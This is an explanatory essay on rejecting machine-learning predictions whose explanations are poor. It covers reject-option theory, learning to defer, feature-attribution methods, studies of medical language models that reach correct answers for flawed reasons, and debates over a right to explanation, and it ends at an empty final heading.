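# Rejecting automated decisions because their explanations are poor

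## What it means to reject a decision because of its explanation

Lenders and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide cases. The predictor, the model that produces the decision or score, learns from past cases. Some systems have a reject option, which withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves those cases to a person. Many systems now issue an explanation with each prediction. In *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) proposed that a system should also withhold a prediction that it cannot explain properly, even if the prediction is correct.

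In an invented example, a bank's predictor gives a loan applicant a 10 per cent chance of repaying, and the system recommends refusing her. The prediction is right, and she would have defaulted. The system also produces an explanation, which lists what counted for and against her. The weekday on which she sent in the form is at the top of the list, well above her income and debts. No loan officer would give the weekday as a reason for refusing credit.

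Error-based rejection means holding back a case because the prediction is likely to be wrong, while explanation-based rejection means holding it back because the explanation is of low quality, whether or not the prediction is right. The table shows which kind of rejection is meant to catch each combination of right or wrong prediction and good or bad explanation.

| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
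|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | Neither: the system should issue its output | Explanation-based rejection |
| **Wrong prediction** | Error-based rejection | Either kind |

The loan application belongs in the top right cell. The opposite case, at the bottom left, would be an applicant whom the system refuses because of a low income and heavy debts, but who would have repaid the loan. A loan officer might have given the same explanation, so a rejector (the component that decides whether to issue a decision or hold it back) that judges only explanations would have no reason to hold this one back. Each cell can show only what a rejector is meant to catch. Nobody knows on the day of the decision whether the applicant will repay, so a rejector works from an estimate and will get some cases wrong.

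### The reject option

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with a reject option as a predictor joined to a rejector. For each case, the system returns either the prediction or a special symbol that means "no prediction". C. K. Chow worked on the theory behind such systems in the 1950s, and his paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

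Chow's rule compares the expected cost of deciding with the cost of not deciding. Suppose a wrong decision in either direction costs the bank $2,000 and an analyst's review costs $400. If the predictor assigns probability *p* to the more likely outcome, a decision based on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $2,000. The bank should therefore issue the decision when *p* is at least 0.8 and reject the case when it is lower. For an applicant at 0.7, the expected cost of deciding is $600, so the review is cheaper.

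In *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) assign a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of *d* to a rejection in the two-outcome version. The system chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the probability of being wrong for "yes" or "no" and *d* for rejection. In the bank's case *d* is 0.2. If *d* exceeds one half, the system never rejects, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time. Bartlett and Wegkamp also interpret *d* as the highest chance of error that the user will tolerate on a single case, which is often the easier way to choose it.

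Suppose the bank has 100 applications, of which 60 have a *p* of 0.95, 25 have 0.85 and 15 have 0.6. If it decides them all automatically, it can expect 12.75 errors, at a cost of $25,500. If it rejects the 15 doubtful ones, as Chow's rule requires, it can expect 6.75 errors among the other 85, and errors and reviews together cost $19,500. Rejecting the middle group as well reduces the expected errors to 3, but the bank then pays for 40 reviews and the total rises to $22,000. In this example, a stricter rejector makes fewer errors on the cases it lets through, but past a certain point the extra reviews cost more than the errors they prevent.

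All this arithmetic depends on the predictor's probabilities being accurate. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the confidence scores are the true probabilities, and is no longer appropriate when they are estimated from data, as they nearly always are. If only 75 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.9 turn out as predicted, the bank will issue decisions that the rule would have held back had it used the true probability of 0.75.

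A prediction may be at risk for two reasons, and the survey names a type of rejection after each. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between the features (the facts recorded about a case) and the outcome. Two applicants may fill in identical forms, yet only one repays, because the form leaves out something that matters. Or the model may be too simple for the pattern, like a straight line drawn through a curve. More training data fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection covers cases that are very unlike the training data. The situation may be too rare to have come up before, a sensor may have broken, somebody may have built an input to mislead the model, or the world may have changed since the data was collected. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same distinction.

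Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection need different measurements. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. A predictor can return 0.95 for an applicant who resembles nobody in its records, because many common models learn only how outcomes depend on features, not which combinations of features are usual. A novelty rejector therefore needs another measure, such as the distance from the new case to its nearest neighbours in the training set. Both types are useful in lending. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, suggests that a model should defer borderline applications to a human analyst to reduce the risk of unjust refusals for people with atypical profiles.

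Neither type would stop the refusal in the loan example. The predictor gives a 90 per cent chance of default, above the threshold of 0.8, and we can suppose that the bank has seen hundreds of similar applicants. An error-based rejector works as intended when it lets this case through, because the prediction is right.

### Rejection and learning to defer

The examples so far assume that a review costs $400 for every applicant. Research on learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues began with *Predict Responsibly* (2017), drops that assumption and takes into account how well the human reviewer would do on each case.

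Suppose the predictor has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about each of two applicants, one salaried and one self-employed. Under Chow's rule, both go to the analyst. But suppose the $400 was a rough average, and a review really costs $200 of the analyst's time plus the cost of the analyst's own mistakes. If the analyst misjudges 5 per cent of salaried applicants, referring the salaried applicant costs $300 in expectation, compared with $600 for the automated decision. If the analyst misjudges 25 per cent of self-employed applicants, referring the self-employed applicant costs $700, so the bank does better to keep the automated decision.

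The objectives of rejection learning and learning to defer differ only in the term for cases the system passes to a human. Rejection learning uses a constant, while learning to defer uses the loss from the human's decision, plus any fixed amount the designer adds. *Predict Responsibly* includes a short proof that the two objectives coincide if the human's loss is the same on every case. If an analyst misjudged exactly 10 per cent of every group, mistakes would cost $200 and time would cost $200, so the flat $400 would be correct.

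Learning to defer to a person requires data about that person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train a classifier and a rejector using only samples of the expert's decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard problem with several experts, where the best expert for a case is the one with the lowest expected loss plus consultation fee. It then adds a choice of what information the expert should see.

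The term "deferral" can mislead because it also commonly means passing any rejected case to a person, even if the system has learned nothing about that person. Most explanation-based rejection so far uses only this simpler kind of deferral.

### How to read a list of relevance scores

The explanation in the loan example is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a relevance score for its contribution to the prediction. The component that produces it, called the explainer, may be separate from the predictor. The numbers in this example are invented. The predictor outputs a probability of repayment, and its average output over the bank's past applicants is 0.80. Here is the applicant's full list of scores.

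| Feature | Applicant's value | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday of application | Saturday | −0.45 |
| Yearly income | $21,000 | −0.15 |
| Existing debt | $18,000 | −0.12 |
| Years in current job | 6 | +0.02 |

Each score shows how much a feature raised (plus) or lowered (minus) the predicted chance of repayment. The scores add up to −0.70, the change from the average of 0.80 to this applicant's 0.10, and the weekday accounts for nearly two thirds of it.

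Scores that add up in this way are characteristic of SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and the average one. To score income, SHAP takes a subset of the other features, measures how much the output changes when income is added, and repeats this for every possible subset. Values from background cases replace the features left out. The score is a weighted average of these changes. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. Stradiotti and colleagues used a version called KernelSHAP, with 100 samples per explanation and the predictor's training data as the background.

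LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the application, runs the predictor on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The model's coefficients are the relevance scores. They describe how the predictor behaves near one case and, unlike SHAP scores, need not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. A score of −0.45 therefore measures a different quantity in LIME than in SHAP, though the sign has the same meaning in both.

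With either method, the scores describe the predictor. A score of −0.45 for Saturday does not mean that people who apply on Saturdays are bad borrowers, or guarantee that the applicant would gain 45 points by applying on Tuesday. The scores may also describe the predictor inaccurately, because both methods are approximate, and a second run with new random samples can produce somewhat different numbers. The loan officer sees the same bad explanation whether the weekday is at the top of the list because the predictor relies on it or because the explainer misrepresents the predictor.

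### The formal definition

Stradiotti and colleagues define a system with three parts: a predictor *f*, an explainer *e* and a rejector *r*. For a case *x* the system first computes the prediction *f*(*x*) and then its explanation *z*, which here is the list of relevance scores. The rejector gives the explanation a quality score *r*(*z*), with lower scores for worse explanations, and the system compares that score with a threshold τ:

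- if *r*(*z*) ≥ τ, the system issues the pair (*f*(*x*), *z*);
- if *r*(*z*) < τ, it issues neither the prediction nor the explanation.

If explanations must score at least 0.5 and the explanation that lists the weekday first scores 0.2, the bank's loan officer sees no recommendation and decides the application from the file.

An explanation-based rejector examines the explanation, whereas an error-based rejector examines the case or the prediction. Some novelty rejectors filter cases before the predictor runs, which saves computation, but an explanation-based rejector can act only after the system has produced both a prediction and an explanation, so the system withholds an answer it already has. The definition does not allow the system to compromise by giving the officer the prediction without the explanation, or with a better one. It also does not include how well the officer would decide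 the case, or whether the officer could give a better reason than the weekday, so in the terms of the previous section it describes rejection and not learning to defer.

The authors propose this because poor explanations can distort people's trust in a system and their later decisions. They imagine a doctor who is correctly advised that a skin lesion needs no further action. The doctor sees that the advice is based on the lesion's size, thinks size is irrelevant, and orders needless examinations. The authors argue that if models hand over to people the predictions they cannot properly explain, the decisions the models still make will rest on reasoning that people have validated.

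Rejection then depends on *r*, which scores the quality of an explanation as the user would judge it. The method that Stradiotti and colleagues built, first called ULER and now REX, learns this score from people's judgments of explanations. It does not aim to make the accepted predictions more accurate. Stradiotti and colleagues expect only a marginal gain in accuracy, from rejecting wrong predictions whose explanations also clash with an expert's reasoning. They recommend adding an ordinary error-based rejector to catch wrong predictions that have good explanations. The simplest way to combine the two is to hold a case back if either one rejects it, a rule that Hendrickx and colleagues describe for rejectors in general. The bank's analysts would then receive both the doubtful predictions and the badly explained ones, which is much more work than Chow's rule alone would send them unless the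 two groups largely overlap.

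## Checking whether a model is right for the wrong reasons

Explanation-based rejection is worth adding to a system only if correct predictions fairly often come with bad explanations and the predictor's confidence doesn't already identify those cases. If the predictor had been unsure about the loan applicant whose explanation listed the weekday first, an ordinary error-based rejector would have sent her application to an analyst. Most of the evidence on both conditions comes from language models answering medical questions, where the explanations are sentences rather than relevance scores.

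### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, rather than on the evidence that makes the answer right. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a productive cough and a fever, without interpreting the X-ray, because those symptoms tend to occur with pneumonia in the training data.

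Suppose that 90 of every 100 training patients with a cough and a fever had pneumonia. A model that ignores the X-ray can give each such patient a 90 per cent chance of pneumonia and be right nine times out of ten. Its confidence is accurate, as Chow's rule requires, so an error-based rejector with a threshold of 0.8 accepts all of these diagnoses. At a clinic where cough and fever usually mean influenza, the model still gives a 90 per cent chance of pneumonia, and most of its diagnoses are wrong. Stradiotti and colleagues cite shortcuts because a model that uses them can make accurate, confident predictions from the wrong features.

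### Grading the reasons behind correct answers

Spanish medical graduates compete for specialty training posts in a multiple-choice exam called the MIR. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave the exam to four open language models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. The three larger models would have ranked roughly between 600th and 3,000th in the country.

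To test the reasoning, the authors asked each model to say whether it would mark each option, and to give a one-sentence clinical reason. They used questions on which physicians had published comments about the individual options, and kept the 108 where the physician's answer matched the official key. A larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, then graded the reasons. It received the question, the key, the physician's comment and the model's reason, and chose one of three labels:

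- "same", if the reason matched the physician's key reason;
- "valid", if it was different but clinically correct and sufficient;
- "wrong", if it was clinically wrong, unsupported, irrelevant or too vague, or argued for the wrong verdict.

The grader judged 11–21 per cent of the reasons for dismissing wrong options to be incorrect, depending on the model. The share of correct answers with at least one such reason was 13 per cent for Gemma-3-27B, 15 per cent for MedGemma-27B, 19 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 38 per cent for Qwen3-8B. These shares can be higher than the rate for single reasons because a question has up to three wrong options, and one incorrect reason is enough for an answer to be counted. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which made no detectable difference here.

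One question described a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips had recently become clubbed. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis for the wrong reason, stating that fibrosis does not usually cause clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, and the physician had ruled it out because it would not cause clubbing so suddenly.

The grader made mistakes too. One option in another question stated that a patient with diabetic kidney disease was unlikely to have a high level of protein in the urine. The models rejected it because a high level is likely. The physician gave the same reason, but the grader marked three of the four models wrong. According to the paper, such errors on negatively worded options inflate the rate for every model. No physician checked the grading, so we don't know by how much.

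In an earlier study, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), nine physicians judged GPT-4V's reasoning on 207 image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found flawed reasoning behind 35.5 per cent of its correct answers, most often in its description of the image. Automated grading alone therefore does not explain a problem of this size, although GPT-4V is now an old model.

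The measured rate of flawed reasoning also depends on the cut-off. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning in 50–69 per cent of the correct answers of three small language models. Three other models scored each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and an answer counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. If all other steps score 1, a single step scored 0 makes a four-step answer flawed (average 0.75) but not a five-step answer (average 0.8). The rates in these studies are not comparable, but all are high enough to meet the first condition for the models tested.

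### Confidence in well and badly reasoned answers

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also compared the models' confidence in correct answers that had wrong reasons with their confidence in correct answers that had sound ones. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option when it answered without explaining. Depending on the model, average confidence was between 0.004 lower and 0.020 higher for the answers with wrong reasons. The difference was statistically distinguishable from zero only for Qwen3-14B, which was more confident in its badly reasoned answers. The confidence that the models stated in words did not separate the two groups either.

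This result calls for caution because average confidence over the whole examination was already between 0.91 and 0.99, which leaves little room for a gap. Scores in a narrow range can still rank cases usefully, and these did so for errors. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was about 0.80 for the three larger models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper reports no AUROC for sound against unsound reasons, which would have been more informative.

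The percentages also imply small groups, with only about 9 badly reasoned correct answers for Gemma-3-27B and 23 for Qwen3-8B. Grading errors would shrink any real gap in confidence, because they put soundly reasoned answers into the wrong group. The main measure of confidence came from a separate run. Asking for reasons lowered accuracy by 4 or 5 points for three models and by 15 for Gemma-3-27B, so the confidence did not always belong to the response that contained the reasons. The study makes a large drop in confidence unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one.

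Other work suggests that the link between confidence and reasoning quality varies from model to model. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the reasoning of nine open models out of 100. Narrowing the sample from the most confident half of the outputs to the most confident tenth raised one small DeepSeek model's average score from 72.2 to 79.9 but lowered Phi-4-Reasoning's from 81.5 to 69.7. Many of Phi's confident outputs reached the right answer and then repeated themselves, and repetition raises the probabilities used to calculate confidence. The averages include outputs with wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the second condition.

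*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) offers some evidence on relevance scores by comparing repeated SHAP explanations of the same prediction. Explanations generally varied more for predictions near 0.5 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1, so confidence gave some indication of stability. But even for confident predictions, the order of the features could change between runs, sometimes about as much as in a randomised comparison. On a credit dataset, several types of model gave less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to explanation quality in the tests of REX, where it ranked good explanations above bad ones with an AUROC of 0.62 on one medical dataset and only 0.24 on another.

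### Removing the reasons a model cites

A physician can accept a reason that had no influence on the answer, so faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the prediction, needs a different test. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. It then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer. If a model cites five concepts and its answer changes for three of them, it scores 0.6.

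The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. This could mean that the models' explanations were less faithful when their answers were correct, but there are also two ways the measure itself could produce this pattern.

An unsteady answer changes easily. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a hard question in six runs out of ten. If we ask again without removing anything, the answer will differ from the usual one about four times in ten, so the model would score around 0.4 whatever it cited. A model that always gives the same answer to an easy question would score 0 on that test. Even without random sampling, a small edit can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Bolla and colleagues found that scores fell as answers became more consistent across runs, with a correlation of −0.466. They suggest that consistent answers may reflect stable shortcuts,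 but unsteadiness would produce the same correlation.

Their paraphrasing test gives a rough idea of how unsteady the answers were. They reworded each question three times, trying not to change its content, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. The table compares the two kinds of edit.

| Model | Answer changed after removal of a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
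| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, a supposedly harmless paraphrase changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. The comparison is imperfect because a paraphrase alters more words than a removal, but it suggests that a changed answer doesn't always prove the missing concept mattered. Removal had a clearer effect on the first three models.

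The other possible artefact is redundancy. An easy case may contain four clues that all point to the same diagnosis. A model could use all four and keep its answer when any one is removed, which would give it a score of 0. Scores were much lower on easy questions. MiniMax averaged 0.035 on these and 0.382 on hard ones. Since models are right more often on easy questions, correct answers would score lower than wrong ones even if their explanations were equally faithful.

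Ruling these out would require removing uncited details of similar length as a control, and comparing right and wrong answers of equal difficulty. The paper reports neither test. It does acknowledge that redundant clues can remain after a removal and that the score can err in both directions. The gap between 0.212 and 0.398 is therefore weak evidence that correct answers have less faithful explanations.

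### Explanations and answers about medical images

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, sorted cases into the four combinations of right or wrong answer and right or wrong reasoning. They gave mammograms to four models that accept both images and text, and asked for an answer, a confidence score for every option and a one-sentence explanation. The two tasks were to rate breast density and to choose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to record their assessment of a mammogram.

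The models' answers and reasoning were mostly either both right or both wrong. On the main dataset, fewer than 5 per cent of cases combined a wrong answer with right reasoning. But on BI-RADS, both were wrong in 56 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model. None of the four models was as accurate as a rule that always picks the most common category, so they poorly represent a system that anyone would deploy.

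Explanation-based rejection is concerned with correct answers, and agreement was weaker for these. MedGemma-4B chose the right BI-RADS category in 42 per cent of all cases, and both its category and its reasoning were right in 34 per cent. About a fifth of its correct answers therefore had explanations that pointed to a different category or to none.

Even this may understate the problem, because "right reasoning" means only that the explanation names or implies the correct category. In one case the correct category was 0, which calls for further assessment. InternVL3-8B chose 0 but described the breast as normal, a finding that belongs in category 1. The paper uses this case to show that an explanation can agree with a correct answer without supporting it.

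MedGemma-4B's confidence was a poor guide to whether it had any evidence. When it received an unrelated photograph, a blank image or no image instead of the mammogram, it still chose a BI-RADS category every time, with an average confidence of about 95 out of 100.

Gu and colleagues used the same kind of test on stronger models in 2025. They selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 20 per cent. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the image and 37.7 per cent without it. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 per cent without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response.

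The next test replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which ought to make a question easier. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent with the image but fell to 20 per cent without it, so its earlier success without the image had probably depended on familiar combinations of question and options. Some of the questions are also public, and the models may have memorised them. These results show that a model can reach many right answers without the evidence, but not that it ignores the image when it has one. The paper did not compare the model's confidence between the two kinds of correct answer.

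### How to run the audit

A bank could check both conditions on its own predictor. It would first run the predictor and the explainer on a random sample of past loans that the predictor did not train on, and keep the cases where the prediction was right. The bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the results may not hold for people unlike its past borrowers.

Loan officers then grade the explanations without seeing the confidence scores. They need written definitions of the grades, such as the "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect" used by Jin and colleagues. At least two officers should grade some of the same cases. When Jin and colleagues tried this on 34 questions, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.47 for image descriptions to 0.70 for reasoning. If a language model does the grading,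 officers should also grade a random part of the sample and compare the results.

The officers can also check whether the weekday influenced a prediction by changing it, running the predictor again, and comparing the effect with that of changing a feature that had a low relevance score. With a language model, an auditor can ask separate questions about the facts that would support its answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) applies this method to questions that ask a model to choose between two candidates. One model answered both supporting questions correctly in only 62 per cent of the cases where it had picked the right candidate.

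Suppose the officers grade 200 correct predictions and find 40 bad explanations, a rate of 20 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 15 to 26 per cent by Wilson's method, which Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also used. The bank then calculates the AUROC of confidence, which here is the probability that a well-explained prediction has higher confidence than a badly explained one. If the true value is 0.5, a sample of this size will usually give a result between 0.4 and 0.6. With only 9 bad explanations among 67 correct answers, as for Gemma-3-27B on the MIR, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.7, which is too wide to be of much use.

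Finally, the bank counts how many of the 40 badly explained predictions fall below its existing confidence threshold of 0.8. If 30 do, analysts already see most of these cases, and an explanation-based rejector could catch at most ten more. If only four do, the bank would issue the other 36 without an analyst seeing them.

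## Deciding whether a bad explanation should stop a correct prediction

Suppose the bank's audit finds 36 correct predictions that have bad explanations but meet its confidence threshold. Sending such cases to analysts takes time and cannot make the predictions more correct. If a refusal is right, an analyst can at best refuse the same applicant for a better reason.

Arguments for deferring these cases often run together three claims:

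- a bad explanation is evidence that the prediction is wrong, or will be when conditions change;
- a decision with a bad explanation wrongs the person it affects, even if it is right;
- a bad explanation prevents an overseer from checking the decision.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A bank may wrong an applicant by refusing her for a nonsensical reason even if the refusal contains no error, and an officer with her file can check the refusal regardless of the explanation. The claims also support different remedies. Sometimes a better explanation or a warning would be enough, without withholding the prediction.

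### Evidence of error

The argument from shortcuts runs as follows.

1. The explanation shows that the predictor relied on the weekday.
2. The weekday has no stable connection with repayment.
3. So the prediction may fail when conditions change, even if such predictions are right today.
4. A person should therefore decide the case.

Perhaps a broker with risky customers used to send in their forms on Saturdays. After the broker closes, the weekday no longer predicts anything, but the predictor still gives Saturday applicants lower scores.

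The last step follows for today's applicant only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 100 are wrong. If 30 of the wrong predictions and 180 of the 900 right ones have bad explanations, about 14 per cent of the badly explained predictions are wrong. That is above the average of 10 per cent but below the 20 per cent at which the bank's version of Chow's rule sends a case to an analyst. To reach 20 per cent, bad explanations would have to be 2.25 times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. Here the explanation is one more input to an error-based rejector. Stradiotti and colleagues expect their method to improve accuracy only marginally, so reducing today's errors cannot be the only reason to use it.

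Deferral also does not fully prevent future errors. If the predictor uses the weekday, it does so for every applicant, including those for whom the effect is too small to notice. The bank needs to retrain the predictor, and deferring the worst cases is a stopgap until it does.

The main reply is that tested accuracy is enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses Alex John London's 2019 version of this reply, which is about medicine. Medicine often has no theory of why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. On this view, patients do better with a method that has proved accurate than with a less accurate one that somebody can explain, so doctors should not give up accuracy for explanations.

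Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, likewise recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. The bank could test its predictor on loans from another region or a later year. A predictor that relied on the broker's Saturdays would probably do badly on those loans.

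But with aspirin the explanation was missing, whereas the loan applicant's explanation is bad. A bad explanation is more like learning that the patients in a drug's trial recovered because of something else they were taking. Some defenders of opaque systems accept this distinction. Buijsman describes a position called computational reliabilism, under which a system needs more than a good test score to count as reliable. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well and still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is no guide to criminality. The weekday looks like a similar case.

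Validation also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway.

All of this assumes that the predictor did use the weekday. If the explainer misrepresented the predictor, the bad explanation is no evidence about it, and the argument from tested accuracy still holds.

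### A wrong to the person affected

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a proprietary model for evaluating teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses their case to introduce an argument about what institutions owe people.

1. People have a weighty interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence an institution's rules, plan around them and get its mistakes corrected.
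2. They cannot do this unless the institution gives them explanations.
3. Institutions can provide these at a tolerable cost.
4. So people have a right to explanations from institutions that they cannot avoid and that seriously affect their lives.

Vredenburgh notes that false explanations are useless or harmful, because people who act on them get no closer to their goals. For example, an applicant who believes that applying on a Saturday counted against her may reapply on a Tuesday instead of paying off debt.

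Deferral is justified only if we also assume that an institution should not automate a decision it cannot properly explain. Vredenburgh accepts something close to this where the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements. In those cases, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. This is a reason to abandon the whole procedure, but it gives little guidance on which 36 cases to remove from it.

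The explanation Vredenburgh has in mind is a general account of the rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help for people who need it, rather than a list of relevance scores. In one of the paper's examples, the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. A bank that published its lending rules and paid for an adviser would meet much of the duty to explain, even if its relevance scores were bad.

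Vredenburgh values explanations mainly for what people can do with them. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers also owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using opaque systems sometimes violates these duties. This comes closer to the claim that the decision is itself a wrong. If the weekday really lowered the applicant's score by 45 points, the bank arguably failed to consider her properly, even though she would have defaulted. A tidier explanation would only hide that failure, so somebody should review her application afresh. If the predictor relied on her income and debts and the explainer misreported this, the bank owes her only a correct explanation.

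How much a bad explanation for a correct prediction matters depends on why people should be able to contest decisions. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes between contesting a decision to correct errors and being able to contest it as a matter of respect for a litigant's dignity. Someone who cares only about errors has little reason to stop a correct decision because its explanation is poor.

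Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to explanation. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than another way of achieving the same ends. It accepts that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but considers these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems.

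Cordasco et al. (2026) argue that requiring explanations to be both true and open to checking makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go along. This applies to people as well as AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases.

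These objections apply to a general right, which a rejector does not need. A rejector filters case by case, so it suits problems that are rare and scattered. To use one, the bank only has to believe that some refusals deserve a second look.

Withholding a bad explanation has a drawback, because the explanation can be useful evidence. Vredenburgh describes a job applicant, Kyle Behm, who learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Nobody explained his rejections, but his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants could not have done this without an explanation. Still, the score was better than nothing, and *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues for evidentiary rights. A rejector that silently removes the explanation listing the weekday first also removes the applicant's best evidence that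 something is wrong with the predictor. If the bank defers such cases, it should at least keep the explanations and let applicants ask for them.

### An obstacle to oversight

The argument from oversight assumes that predictors make mistakes and that a person must be able to override them. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the computer scientist Hima Lakkaraju says that explanations are really useful for this purpose. The argument also assumes that an overseer can judge a prediction only by checking the grounds for it. On this argument, a bad explanation gives the overseer no grounds to check, so the overseer cannot review the prediction and should decide the case instead.

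The premise about grounds is too strong, because a loan officer who has the applicant's income, debts and employment record can reach her own decision and compare it with the system's. A bad explanation takes away the quicker check of seeing whether the system's reasons hold up. Her own assessment takes about as long as deciding a deferred case, so oversight becomes slower but is still possible. If she has time for that assessment, a warning not to rely on the explanation may be enough. Deferral makes more sense where an officer has 30 seconds per case and would otherwise accept whatever decision is on the screen.

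Buijsman, who defends explainability, concedes that studies of relevance scores have found little or no improvement in how people use AI advice. If well-made scores help overseers so little, overseers cannot lose much by getting poor ones. Buijsman replies that these methods have not yet made systems understandable, so the studies are little evidence of what a proper explanation would do.

Buijsman's ultimate concern is that a person can explain the final decision. This is possible even with an opaque system, as long as its output is not essentially the decision itself. For example, a bank could use AI to find missing documents and inconsistent figures, and leave the decision to an analyst. Explanation-based rejection only partly meets this standard, because in accepted cases the officer is still checking the machine's decision.

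### When a poor explanation spoils good advice

A different kind of harm occurs in an example from Stradiotti and colleagues, where a doctor distrusts correct advice about a skin lesion because the explanation mentions the lesion's size. She was free to check the prediction, but her patient still ended up worse off. If she would have done better without this output, the system should have withheld it.

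Whether she would have done better is an empirical question. Suppose 100 patients have harmless lesions. Without any advice, the doctor orders needless examinations for 30 of them. With correct but badly explained advice she orders 40, and with the same advice and no explanation she orders 10. Withholding both the prediction and the explanation then spares 10 patients an examination, while withholding only the explanation spares 30. If the badly explained advice led to 20 examinations instead of 40, rejecting it would do harm, because even advice she only partly trusted would be better than none. The example supports deferral only if the prediction can't be shown without its explanation, or if showing it that way would be worse than giving no advice.

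The doctor may also be wrong to distrust an explanation based on size. Dermatologists use size too, and the D in the common ABCDE checklist for melanoma stands for diameter. A mole more than about six millimetres across is a warning sign. The useful response might be to explain to her why a small lesion is reassuring. A rejector that learned from her judgments would learn her mistake and keep withholding good advice.

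### Repairing the explainer or replacing the predictor

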